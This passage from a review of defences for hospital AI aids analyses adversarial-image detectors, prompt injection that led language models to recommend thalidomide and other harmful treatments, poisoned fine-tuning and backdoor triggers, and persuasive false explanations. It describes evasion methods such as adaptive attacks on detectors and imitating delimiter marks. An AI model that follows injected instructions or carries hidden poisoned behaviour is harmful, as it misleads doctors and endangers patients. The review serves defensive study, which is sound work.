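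Feature squeezing compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the input. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify an image by reducing the number of colours or smoothing differences between neighbouring pixels. If the model assigns a 92% probability to the original showing a gull but only 30% after smoothing, the image may have been altered. The detector rejects the image if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

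The method assumes that simplifying an image destroys the fine detail an attack depends on but preserves the image's real content. It therefore misses alterations that survive simplification. It can also flag unaltered images whose real content is fine detail. For example, smoothing might erase a faint lung nodule, and the resulting change in the aid's answer would look like an attack.

Other detectors measure how far the model's internal features for an input are from those for its training data. Each layer of an image classifier represents the image as a long list of numbers. The defender records the typical numbers for training images of each class. If the model classifies a new image as a gull but its numbers are far from those of the training gulls, the detector rejects it.

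Detecting altered images by a model's internal features works only if an alteration that changes the answer also makes those features unusual. The detector misses an altered image whose features are typical of the wrong class. It may also reject an unaltered image that comes from a new scanner or shows a rare disease, because such images also differ from the training data. Rejecting them can still be useful in a hospital, since the aid may well be unreliable on them.

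Query monitoring examines a series of inputs instead of a single one. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can search for a damaging alteration by submitting many slightly different versions of an image and watching how the answers change. As *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains, most monitors compare each new query with earlier ones and flag it if it is very similar to any of them. Xu and colleagues point out that an operator who notices failed attempts can exclude the attacker before one succeeds.

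The monitor can catch attackers only if they search for a working alteration by querying the live aid. Attackers with a copy of the model can search on the copy instead, so the aid receives only a single altered image. They can also work on a similar model they have trained, because an alteration made for one model often works on another. The monitor can also raise false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* lists false alarms on harmless inputs as a main weakness of comparing queries in pairs, and a hospital would have many of these alarms, since neighbouring slices of one CT scan look almost identical.

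As a fourth method, *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) proposes deliberately training weaknesses, called "trapdoors", into a model as decoys. A program that searches for an alteration tends to find the easiest way to change the model's answer, and a trapdoor provides one. The defender knows which internal activity the trapdoor produces, so a detector can reject inputs that produce similar activity. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that trapdoors worked on general images, faces and traffic signs with little effect on normal classification.

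Trapdoors rely on the attacker computing the alteration from the protected model, or a close copy, and exploiting the planted weakness because it is the easiest option. They miss alterations that avoid that weakness. The defender must also keep the exact trapdoor secret, because anyone who learns it can use it to study the detector.

### Attackers who know about the detector

High detection rates often come from tests in which the attacker does not know about the detector. In tests by Xu and colleagues, feature squeezing caught 98% of altered handwritten digits and 85% of altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, with about 5% false alarms. Their eleven attacks targeted only the model, and they said that resistance to attackers who know about the detector needed more study. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) soon reported that stronger attacks could easily defeat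 the method with little visible distortion.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how the defender built it but not its exact settings, and one who knew everything. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each detector, they defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

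Testing a detector only against attackers who are unaware of it can be misleading. Two of the ten detectors used machine learning to tell altered images from clean ones, and both caught about 98% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker with full knowledge evaded both every time, using alterations only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, even with an unaware attacker, catching 70% of the altered images meant rejecting 40% of the clean ones.

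*Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a newer result on records that looks better but comes from an easier test. Its detector, which separates altered from clean records of particle-physics events, lowered the share of attacks that fooled the classifier to about 5% to 8%, lower than adversarial training achieved. The test used alterations taken from other runs of the same experiment, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who designs alterations to get past the detector.

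Recent evidence on query monitoring is mixed. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes informed attacks that get past monitors that compare queries in pairs, and proposes analysing the relationships within a whole group of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tests a stricter monitor against an informed attack called OARS. The attack still produced wrong answers, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper argues that any informed attack would face the same difficulty, which is plausible but unproven. A wrong answer on a visibly noisy image would still suit an attacker who wants users to distrust the aid.

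Before the original paper on trapdoors was final, its researchers worked with an outside collaborator to design attacks against the defence, and they report that these attacks weakened it. The 2025 survey mentions only good results against informed attackers, so a reader relying on it would think trapdoors stronger than their inventors do.

One of the better recent results is on detecting patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns that an attacker places on part of a scene. *SpaNN* (2025) tested its patch detector against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to make a patch that was both effective and hard to detect. As the attacker put more weight on hiding the patch, the patch's effect on the model fell faster than the detection rate. A rival detector remained effective in most settings, but its detection rate fell sharply in the most extreme one. SpaNN's developers ran the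 test themselves, using single patches in photographs of people.

The newest papers on detectors of small alterations at least test against informed attackers as standard practice. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts detectors that rely on one model's internal features to work on another, uses attacks that try to fool the model and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking every detector directly, checking that the alterations stay within the limit, and reporting how often the attack fools the model. Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether a detector scored well only because the attack was weak.

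### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

The difference in difficulty between detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly is smaller than it seems. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to alterations up to size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to alterations up to size ε/2, with at least the same accuracy.

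Robust here means that the detector accepts the clean image and classifies it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every version of that image altered by up to ε. The new classifier receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, and works like this:

1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier gives the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and gives the answer for that one.

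The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the clean original, which lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector gives the right answer for every image it accepts, so the classifier's answer is right.

For example, if ε = 8/255, a detector robust to changes of up to 8 in each pixel value (on a 0–255 scale) yields a classifier robust to changes of up to 4. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that one can turn a classifier robust to ε/2 into a detector robust to ε by rejecting any image that the classifier labels differently from a neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on unaltered images may be lower than the classifier's.

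The result gives a quick check on claims about detectors. From the published error rates, a detector's robust accuracy is at least

100% − false alarms − missed attacks − the model's ordinary errors.

Tramèr applies this to a detector with a claimed 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors on CIFAR-10. Those figures imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy against alterations half as large, where the best known classifier reached 10%. Either the detector's designers had made a huge, unreported advance in classification, or the attacks they tested it against were too weak.

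The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers more robust than any then known. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy, when the best had 54%. Results for a detector based on distances between internal features implied 81% on CIFAR-10, when the best had 59%. Tramèr attributes these results to weak tests, since most designers had tried only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14.

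Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, so a weak attack cannot make them look stronger than they are. Among these defences, the best classifier reached 39% against alterations of up to 4/255, and the best detector reached 37% against alterations of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results are close to what one would expect from the theorem.

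The theorem shows only that a fast, robust detector would imply a slow, robust classifier, not that such a detector is impossible. Nobody could run that classifier in practice, because it has to search a vast number of images. The sceptical conclusion therefore follows only if unlimited computing time would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr gives evidence that robust classification is limited mainly by a shortage of training data, but says the question is open. The comparisons also use the best classifiers of 2021, and later progress could make some of the smaller gaps less suspicious.

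Detection also keeps a twofold advantage in the size of the alteration. This could matter in practice, because an attacker who has to double the change to an X-ray may make it visible.

The theorem does not cover some attacks and defences. It assumes a measure of size under which combining two alterations gives one no larger than the sum of their sizes. Patches break this rule, because two small patches in opposite corners do not make one patch of twice the size, so the patch detector's good result does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also does not cover a query monitor, because the monitor's decision depends on earlier queries as well as on the image. Finally, it does not apply when the attacker is unaware of the detector, though a defender can seldom be sure of this.

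### Extra protection where users feel confident

Lu and colleagues propose adding hardening or decoys where users feel confident. The proposal follows from the bird experiment, but they make it in one sentence of their ethical statement and did not test it.

To harden the model as proposed, a defender could give confident cases more weight in adversarial training or train against larger alterations of them. A predictor like the one in the bird experiment could identify these cases, but at that predictor's accuracy, about one case in eight would get the wrong level of protection.

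A bigger worry is that hardening can cause errors even without an attack. Suppose the extra training makes the aid misread an additional two obvious fractures out of every hundred. Doctors would notice most of these errors, which are the kind the proposal is meant to prevent. The defender should check accuracy without an attack separately for the confident cases, because an average over all cases could hide these errors.

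Confidence is also only one factor in the harm an attack does. In the invented hospital figures from the previous section, halving an attacker's chance of success would prevent 0.48 units of harm per attempt on obvious fractures, 0.90 on faint nodules and 1.14 on skin photographs. If only the harm from lost reliance is counted, the reductions are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.90. Protecting the skin photographs prevents the most harm even against an attacker who only wants to drive doctors away, because they are much easier to alter. The proposal makes most sense for choosing between decision types that are about equally exposed.

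Decoys on confident cases are harder to support. Lu and colleagues do not say what kind of decoy they mean. If they mean trapdoors, the evidence is against relying on them here, because the attacker in the bird experiment had full knowledge of the model and its training data, and was therefore better placed than most to discover a trapdoor. A simpler decoy might be a set of made-up patient files that no doctor would ever open, so that any change to them would reveal an intruder. This would not depend on the model, but it would only catch attackers who alter stored files.

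A proper test would compare two hardened aids that have the same overall robust accuracy but differ in whether they give confident cases extra protection, and measure how much users rely on each after an attack. Until someone runs this test, the proposal is a reasonable way to choose between similar options, but it doesn't justify spending much.

### Choosing measures for a hospital imaging aid

A hospital should first separate the images that outsiders can alter from those they cannot easily reach. The tests above used digits, photographs and physics records, so the hospital should also test every choice below on its own images.

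Attacks will probably be rare for scans that stay on the hospital network. The break-even calculation then counts against adversarial training, at least if it lowers ordinary accuracy by anywhere near the seven or eight points that Bunzel found. Controlling who can change the files makes more sense. For example, a digital signature added by the scanner would expose any later change to the image, however much the attacker knew about the aid. This is ordinary computer security, and its value does not depend on any of the studies here.

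The case for adversarial training is stronger for skin photographs that patients send in, because they are more exposed to tampering and a signature from the patient's own phone would prove little. Adversarial training also has better evidence behind it than any detector of small alterations, since its benefits have held up against a standard set of strong attacks. The hospital can train a hardened version, measure its ordinary and robust accuracy on past photographs, and enter both figures in the break-even formula. If the loss of ordinary accuracy is too large, it could try combining a hardened model with an ordinary one. In Bunzel's comparison, one such hybrid, MixedNUTS, lost the least ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, scoring 4.27 points below the best unhardened model.

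Query monitoring is worth adding to the upload page if people outside the hospital can see the aid's answers. Sending the answers only to the doctor is even simpler, because attackers can't guide a search without them. Inside the hospital, the monitor would have few attacks to catch and many similar scans that it could wrongly flag. The evidence supports monitoring only as an obstacle to attackers who must search on the live aid.

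Of the remaining detectors, one based on internal features is probably the most useful, mainly because it can also pick out images unlike those the aid was trained on. The hospital should consider false alarms when setting its threshold. At the 5% rate reported for feature squeezing, 1,000 unaltered scans would produce 50 false alarms. Feature squeezing is easy to try, but it suits only types of image where simplification leaves the signs of disease intact. Either detector may stop a careless attacker, but the hospital should not count on either to stop an informed one. Trapdoors are the lowest priority because they require changes to the model and their inventors have already seen them weakened.

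Before buying a detector, the hospital can ask the supplier for the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary model errors, all measured with attacks aimed at the detector. Suppose each rate is 5% for alterations of up to 8/255. By Tramèr's check, the supplier's claim is equivalent to having a classifier with at least 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. The hospital can train a hardened classifier on the same images, and if that reaches only 60% at 4/255, the hospital should have someone independent attack the detector before any doctor relies on it.

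## Checking the sources and explanations of language-model aids

An aid built on a language model can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with the scan or record it is judging, because it also reads text that other people wrote. Suppose a doctor asks the aid what to give a pregnant patient with nausea. Its software looks up passages from guidelines and the patient's notes, adds them to the doctor's question, and sends the combined text to the model. The model writes a recommendation and an explanation, which the software shows to the doctor.

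An attacker can interfere anywhere along this path. They can corrupt the model before the hospital gets it by slipping false material into its training data. They can plant a false statement in a guideline that the aid will look up, or hide instructions there that the model follows when it reads them, which is called a prompt injection. They can use a malicious browser extension to add instructions to the doctor's question. An attacker with access to the display software can rewrite the explanation after the model has finished.

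False statements and hidden instructions need different defences. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will miss a well-written false guideline, because it contains no hidden instructions.

Most of the evidence below comes from tests without users. The one experiment with people, by Fan and colleagues, tested an attack but no defence against it.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku). They wrote 12 scenarios, each with a useless or dangerous treatment for the attacker to promote, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, oxycodone for a tension headache, or thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. They ran each scenario on each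 model three times with an injection and three times without, for 216 conversations in total.

Each conversation had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. In the milder scenarios, the instructions used the patient's details to make the treatment seem reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, they added invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts.

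With an injection, the models recommended the attacker's treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 (3.7%) without one. Two of the models recommended it every time. Claude-3-haiku did not recommend it in 6 of its 36 conversations, including all three about thalidomide. The patient then asked about safety, and the bad recommendation persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of 108 conversations. Asking the aid whether its advice is safe is therefore a poor way to catch an injection.

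In October 2025, the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, using a simulated browser attack that altered the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. Without the attack, none of the models recommended it. Five runs of one scenario are too few to give a precise rate, and developers have since released newer models. But thalidomide is among the best-known dangers in medicine, and the models' safety training did not reliably stop them from recommending it.

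The small models resisted only in scenarios that the researchers rated as high or extremely high in harm. In the moderate-harm scenarios, such as ginseng for diabetes, the attack worked all 27 times. A doctor would probably reject a recommendation of thalidomide at once and might stop using the aid, but milder bad advice could go unnoticed. So the models' safeguards gave the least protection against an attacker who wants users to accept wrong answers.

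No person made a decision in the study, so it did not measure how much of the bad advice users would follow. The injections were also in the patient's own message, so the success rates may not apply to instructions in a document that the aid retrieves.

Attackers can also hide instructions in images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists hiding places that include invisible characters, file metadata and the image itself. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, report that such injections significantly reduced the accuracy of models looking for malignant lesions. A digital signature from the scanner, suggested earlier as a defense against altered pixels, would also expose instructions added to the file after signing.

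### Poisoned training material

A model can also give bad advice because of what it learned. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared malicious prompts with poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Using notes from real hospital patients, they asked models for advice on vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. The results for GPT-4o were typical:

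| How often GPT-4o recommended | Unaltered | With a malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 88% | 6% | 99.5% | 20% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 1% | 61% | 0.5% | 60% |
| An MRI scan | 30% | 94% | 45.5% | 97% |

Ordinary tests barely revealed the damage. Yang and colleagues tested the clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three public sets of medical questions and described the differences in score as negligible. This slightly understates the differences, because one poisoned version scored 6.5 points below its clean counterpart on one of the sets. But the clean versions differed from each other by 6.1 points on that set, so a hospital that had only the poisoned model could not have told from its score that anything was wrong.

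The poisoned models left a trace in their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest weights that fine-tuning added grew with the share of poisoned training examples. This could become a detection method, but the researchers compared models with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples and gave no false-alarm rate. An attacker who poisoned 5% might leave no visible trace. Shrinking the large weights reduced the attack's success on X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, and reduced it less on tasks that were easier to attack.

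Yang and colleagues found that their attack needed a substantial share of poisoned examples, but other attacks need far fewer. Goh and colleagues cite research in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's output whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They also cite a study in which a model became more likely to write harmful medical text when misinformation made up just 0.001% of its training data. No hospital can search that much text for so little misinformation, which is why much of the defence has to come from controlling the sources of the text.

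### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the doctor's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) explains that language models have no systematic way to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read.

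To defend against injected instructions, the developer can put special marks around the retrieved passages and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. This fails if the attacker knows what the marks look like, because the injected text can imitate the closing mark and appear to come after the passages. The developer can also repeat the doctor's question after the passages so that the model still answers it, or train the model on examples of injections until it learns to ignore them.

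A filter is a separate program that looks for injected text before the model reads it. Filters that search for known phrases have the same weakness as marks, since an attacker who knows the phrases can avoid them. False alarms are also likely in medical writing, because genuine guidelines are full of commands such as "stop the drug if a rash appears". If an aid retrieves 20 passages for each question and the filter wrongly flags 1% of clean passages, it will interrupt about 18% of questions even when there is no attacker. A hospital should ask for a filter's false-alarm rate on clinical text, measured per question as well as per passage.

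Published success rates for these defences overstate how well they work against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get round a model's rules. Most failed in over 90% of attacks, although the originally published failure rates for the majority were near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a separate test in which attackers got past each of eight injection defences more than half the time. Weak tests also produced high scores for earlier detectors of altered images.

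*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with over 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary software to check each response before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

But that test measured whether the model leaked secrets, and software can search a response for a secret it already knows. Wrong advice is harder to find this way because it has no fixed wording. Lee and colleagues argue that injected recommendations are so hard to distinguish from normal ones that defenders should focus on stopping the injection instead of filtering the advice afterwards.

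Each position is right about some decisions. A hospital can write a rule that blocks any recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant patient, and the rule will work however the attacker manipulated the model. It can write similar rules for maximum doses and known drug interactions, but not for whether a cough needs further tests. Output checks are therefore a strong defence against a limited set of errors. They are probably the best place to start, because a hospital can list the worst of those errors in advance.

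### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where a text or model came from and who has changed it since. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers document the sources of their training data and the filters they applied. If a developer fine-tunes a model on hospital notes, for example, the record should name the systems that produced the notes and the period they cover. Anyone who supplies an open model should be able to show where it came from and how people have modified it.

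The model's history matters because later training may not remove a problem. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which hidden behaviours survived fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. A hospital that downloads a tampered model might therefore fail to fix it with safety training. Goh and colleagues recommend checking the model's recorded history, testing for hidden triggers, and investigating any model that fails after passing the earlier checks, since the failure could indicate a sophisticated attack.

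The hospital can also decide in advance which sources an aid may look up while in use. The software can fetch guidelines only from approved publishers, check that each file matches the version a pharmacist approved, and show the doctor which passage supports each claim. The aid can still use a document that a patient uploads for information about that patient, but the software should not let the aid use it as evidence about a drug.

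*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that defences that withstand adaptive attackers tend to use things an attacker cannot easily manipulate, such as provenance and disagreement between models. An attacker can reword an injection a thousand times with little effort, but rewording will not make it come from an approved publisher. Disagreement between models is less reliable here because two models that read the same false guideline may well agree, so the second should work from different sources.

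Provenance checks do not help if the approved source is wrong or the attacker has an authorised account. They also do not detect whether someone has rewritten an explanation on its way to the screen, unless the software signs the model's output and the display checks the signature.

Goh and colleagues propose combining these measures in a framework with four layers: checking who is using the system, screening the input, controlling the output, and requiring a person to approve important actions. They report no test of the framework. The last layer needs particular care in a decision aid, because a person already makes every decision there and the attacker aims to mislead that person.

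### Checking claims against a trusted knowledge base

If a false statement reaches the model's answer, software can still compare the answer with facts from other sources. In *TripleCheck*, González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) describe a system that breaks an answer into factual triples, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. For instance, "Thalidomide is safe in pregnancy" would become *thalidomide – safe in – pregnancy*. The system checks every triple against both the text the aid retrieved and a separate source of biomedical knowledge.

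Comparing an answer with the retrieved text can catch a claim the model made up, because the claim will probably be missing from that text. It can't catch a false claim that came from a poisoned guideline, because the retrieved text will support it. Only a comparison with a separate source can catch that error. A defender buying a fact-checker to protect against attacks should therefore make sure that it does more than confirm that answers match their citations.

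For detection rates, the most useful figures come from the study of 0.001% misinformation mentioned above. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, its researchers checked the poisoned model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are large databases of medical facts and the links between them. The check caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were in fact unsafe. (The combined score in the same review implies that the second figure was nearer 80%.)

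The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the test answers were unsafe, so it would be much lower in a hospital where attacks are rare. If half of the test answers were unsafe, the figures imply that the check wrongly flags 21% of safe ones. If an attacker had made 10 of 10,000 answers unsafe, the check would then catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 safe answers. If only a tenth of the test answers were unsafe, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.3%, or 235 wrong flags for the same 9 catches. Both rates are too high for the check to work as an alarm on every answer, but the lower one might be acceptable if flags were used only to have a pharmacist look again at high-risk prescriptions.

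A knowledge base isn't automatically trustworthy either. Researchers build biomedical knowledge graphs largely from published papers, and a language model can write something that looks like a paper. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt the graphs this way. A hospital can reduce the risk by checking important claims against a source that named experts maintain, such as its own drug formulary. Such a source covers fewer claims, but an attacker cannot alter it by publishing a paper.

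*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (2025) argues for automatic checks on the grounds that clinical studies are often too slow or too limited in scope to keep pace with new models. This is a good reason to use the checks between studies, but it does not show how users respond when the software marks two of an answer's five claims as doubtful.

### Explanations written to persuade

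Every check so far looks for a false statement or an instruction. An attacker can also leave a wrong answer unchanged and alter its explanation. Fan and colleagues tested how much the style of an explanation helps such an attack. In their experiment, participants who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones on a seven-point scale.

The researchers varied the explanations along four dimensions:

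- **Reasoning:** for example, step-by-step argument, an analogy, or a description of what would have changed the answer.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or neither.
- **Tone:** neutral, flattering or empathetic.
- **Presentation:** plain text or visual emphasis.

The researchers told a language model to defend a given answer in a given style. Smaller models checked that each explanation followed the instructions, and the researchers discarded the least convincing explanations. Participants therefore saw only the more convincing ones, as they would if a real attacker had chosen them.

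Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently across subjects, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or empathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that false explanations persuade best when they resemble expert communication. The averages for each dimension support this better than the paper's ranking of complete styles, in which the top style gained 0.91 points. The design allows 126 styles, so each received few ratings. Fifteen of the 20 styles at the top and bottom of the ranking use equations or proofs, which participants saw only in questions on mathematics and logic. Those styles had the fewest ratings, and small samples tend to produce extreme averages.

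Trust also varied with the difficulty and subject of the question. The averages below for right answers to medium and hard questions are derived from the paper's regression.

| Questions | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
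| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Participants clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on easy questions, but they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions and in medicine and business. The difference in medicine is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its p-value of 0.0007 is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated ratings as independent although each participant gave many.

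The medical result is also hard to interpret. In its definitions, the paper describes the explanations for right answers as having no persuasive style, but in its description of the experiment, it says that right and wrong answers used the same template. If the definitions are accurate, participants may have preferred the explanations for wrong answers only because those were written more persuasively. The survey page also asked how much participants trusted the explanation, which is not quite the same as trusting the answer.

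Fan and colleagues suggest that false explanations work best in factual subjects, where citations and numbers seem natural. But politics and history are as factual as biology, and participants rated wrong answers in those two subjects 1.29 points lower. A simpler explanation is that people did well on subjects they knew something about. If so, a radiologist might do much better than these participants on radiology but no better on pharmacology. The aid still needs to be tested with its actual users, and Fan and colleagues themselves say that trained professionals may respond differently.

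### A flaw in the finding on repeated detection

Fan and colleagues also report that repeatedly detecting attacks erodes trust. Average trust in the next question was 4.1 after one detected attack and nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. But the researchers counted any trust rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, without asking participants whether they had detected an attack. Ten detections in a row are therefore ten low ratings in a row, and the people who give those may distrust every answer they see.

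An invented example shows how this could produce the whole effect. Suppose each participant's trust stays constant, and a tenth of participants are sceptics, who give an average rating of 2 and a low rating 90% of the time. The others give an average rating of 5 and a low rating 20% of the time. Among people who have just given one low rating, a third are sceptics, so the average next rating is 4.0. After three low ratings in a row, 91% are sceptics and the average is 2.3. After ten, it is 2.0. Trust seems to collapse because sceptics make up a growing share of the people being averaged.

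The reported recovery has a similar problem. According to the paper, trust rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 as participants saw up to ten sound explanations in a row. But each participant saw only 10 right answers, randomly mixed with 30 wrong ones, and the chance of all 10 appearing in a row is about 1 in 27 million. The streaks were most likely runs of high ratings, which would select trusting people just as the other streaks selected sceptics.

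The comparison that used the random order is a better guide. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong made almost no difference to the next rating (0.01 points). Across the session, trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 over 40 questions. Tiredness could explain a drop that small, and the experiment had no comparison group with a mostly correct aid to rule this out. Participants never learned the right answers, so they had little reason to change their opinion of the aid after an error they had missed. The experiment therefore gives defenders no basis for expecting users to become wary on their own.

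### Templates, verified claims and policies that adapt to risk

Fan and colleagues propose three defences and tested none of them.

One proposal is to make the aid explain itself in a fixed template, with step-by-step reasoning, stated uncertainty and little freedom to rephrase. This would remove flattery and emotional appeals, but those were the less effective styles in the experiment. One of the most persuasive combinations was step-by-step reasoning with citations and a neutral tone, which is close to what the template would produce. The attacker could also fill in the stated uncertainty. Templates give no protection if the attacker controls their settings, as in the clinical example that Fan and colleagues use to describe the threat.

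A template might still help by letting software check explanations. If every explanation must state the drug, the dose, the patient's kidney function and the guideline in separate fields, software can check each field against a record. Fan and colleagues suggest comparing templates with free-form explanations in an experiment like theirs, which should include a template with checked fields.

The proposal to verify claims has better support. Software looks up every number and citation, marks each one as verified or unverifiable, and can block an explanation that contains unverifiable claims. This targets the type of evidence that raised trust most consistently, and in the knowledge-graph results, software caught many false medical claims but also raised false alarms. Ordinary software can do the lookup, so an attacker cannot defeat it just by persuading the model.

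An attacker can argue for a wrong answer using only true statements. For example, an explanation might correctly cite a trial showing that a drug works but omit that the trial excluded patients like the one being treated. Software that checks each claim would label them all "verified", which could make the wrong recommendation more convincing. The label should therefore show what the software checked, such as that the cited trial exists and reports the stated figure. It should also come from a separate part of the system, so that an attacker who can edit the explanation cannot also edit the label.

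The remaining proposal is to adapt to risk by giving stronger statements of uncertainty or warnings on hard questions, in subjects where users trust wrong answers, and to users unfamiliar with AI. The experiment's results on difficulty give this some support, but a language model rated the difficulty. A hospital would do better to judge difficulty by measuring how often its own doctors agree on a type of case.

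The evidence for adapting to individual users is weaker. People with strong initial trust in AI distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other group, by 1.17 points, although Fan and colleagues describe them as among the most vulnerable. This group had only about five people. Younger and less educated participants did less well at telling right answers from wrong ones, but some participants came from a university, so many of the youngest were probably students who had not finished their degrees. The study cannot separate age from education, and neither would be a good reason to give one doctor more warnings than another.

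Warnings would also lower trust in right answers, which people already trusted less than wrong ones on the hard and medical questions. A safer use of risk estimates is to decide which answers to check. The hospital could have software verify every claim about a high-risk prescription, send the doubtful ones to a pharmacist, and skip routine questions. A mistaken risk estimate would then waste some of the pharmacist's time but would not lead doctors to distrust good advice.

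## Alerting users to a suspected attack

A detector can flag a scan without proving that anyone tampered with it, and the defender then has to decide whether to tell the doctor. An alert is useful only if users would otherwise miss the attack and the alert leads them to better decisions. The closest evidence on whether alerts improve decisions comes from people operating vehicles, not from people weighing an aid's recommendations.

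### What people notice unaided

Even radiologists, who examine images for a living, can miss altered ones. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used a generative model to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images reversed a diagnostic AI's answer in 69% of the cases it had got right. Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images was real. Half were altered, and the radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of those.

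Next, the radiologists studied 100 altered images beside their originals, and then judged a new set of 440.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered images spotted, before and after training | Real images not accepted as real, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 0%, 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% |
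| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% |

On average, training raised the share of altered images that readers spotted from 46% to 49%, and the share of real images they doubted from 17% to 22%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside. The figures clearly support this only for the third reader. The second reader spotted more altered images mostly by doubting more images overall.

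The radiologists knew from the question to look for fakes. They also had no patient history or earlier scans, which could have exposed an added tumour. Radiologists who have no reason to suspect tampering may notice almost none of it. In an experiment with lung CT scans, three radiologists made diagnoses without knowing that some scans were altered. They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with fake tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which real tumours had been removed. Only one of them mentioned anything odd, some noise near where a tumour had been removed.

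Both of these attacks change what the picture shows, so they mislead the doctor as well as the AI. An ordinary adversarial example is easier to catch in one respect, because the aid's wrong answer contradicts a picture that still looks right.

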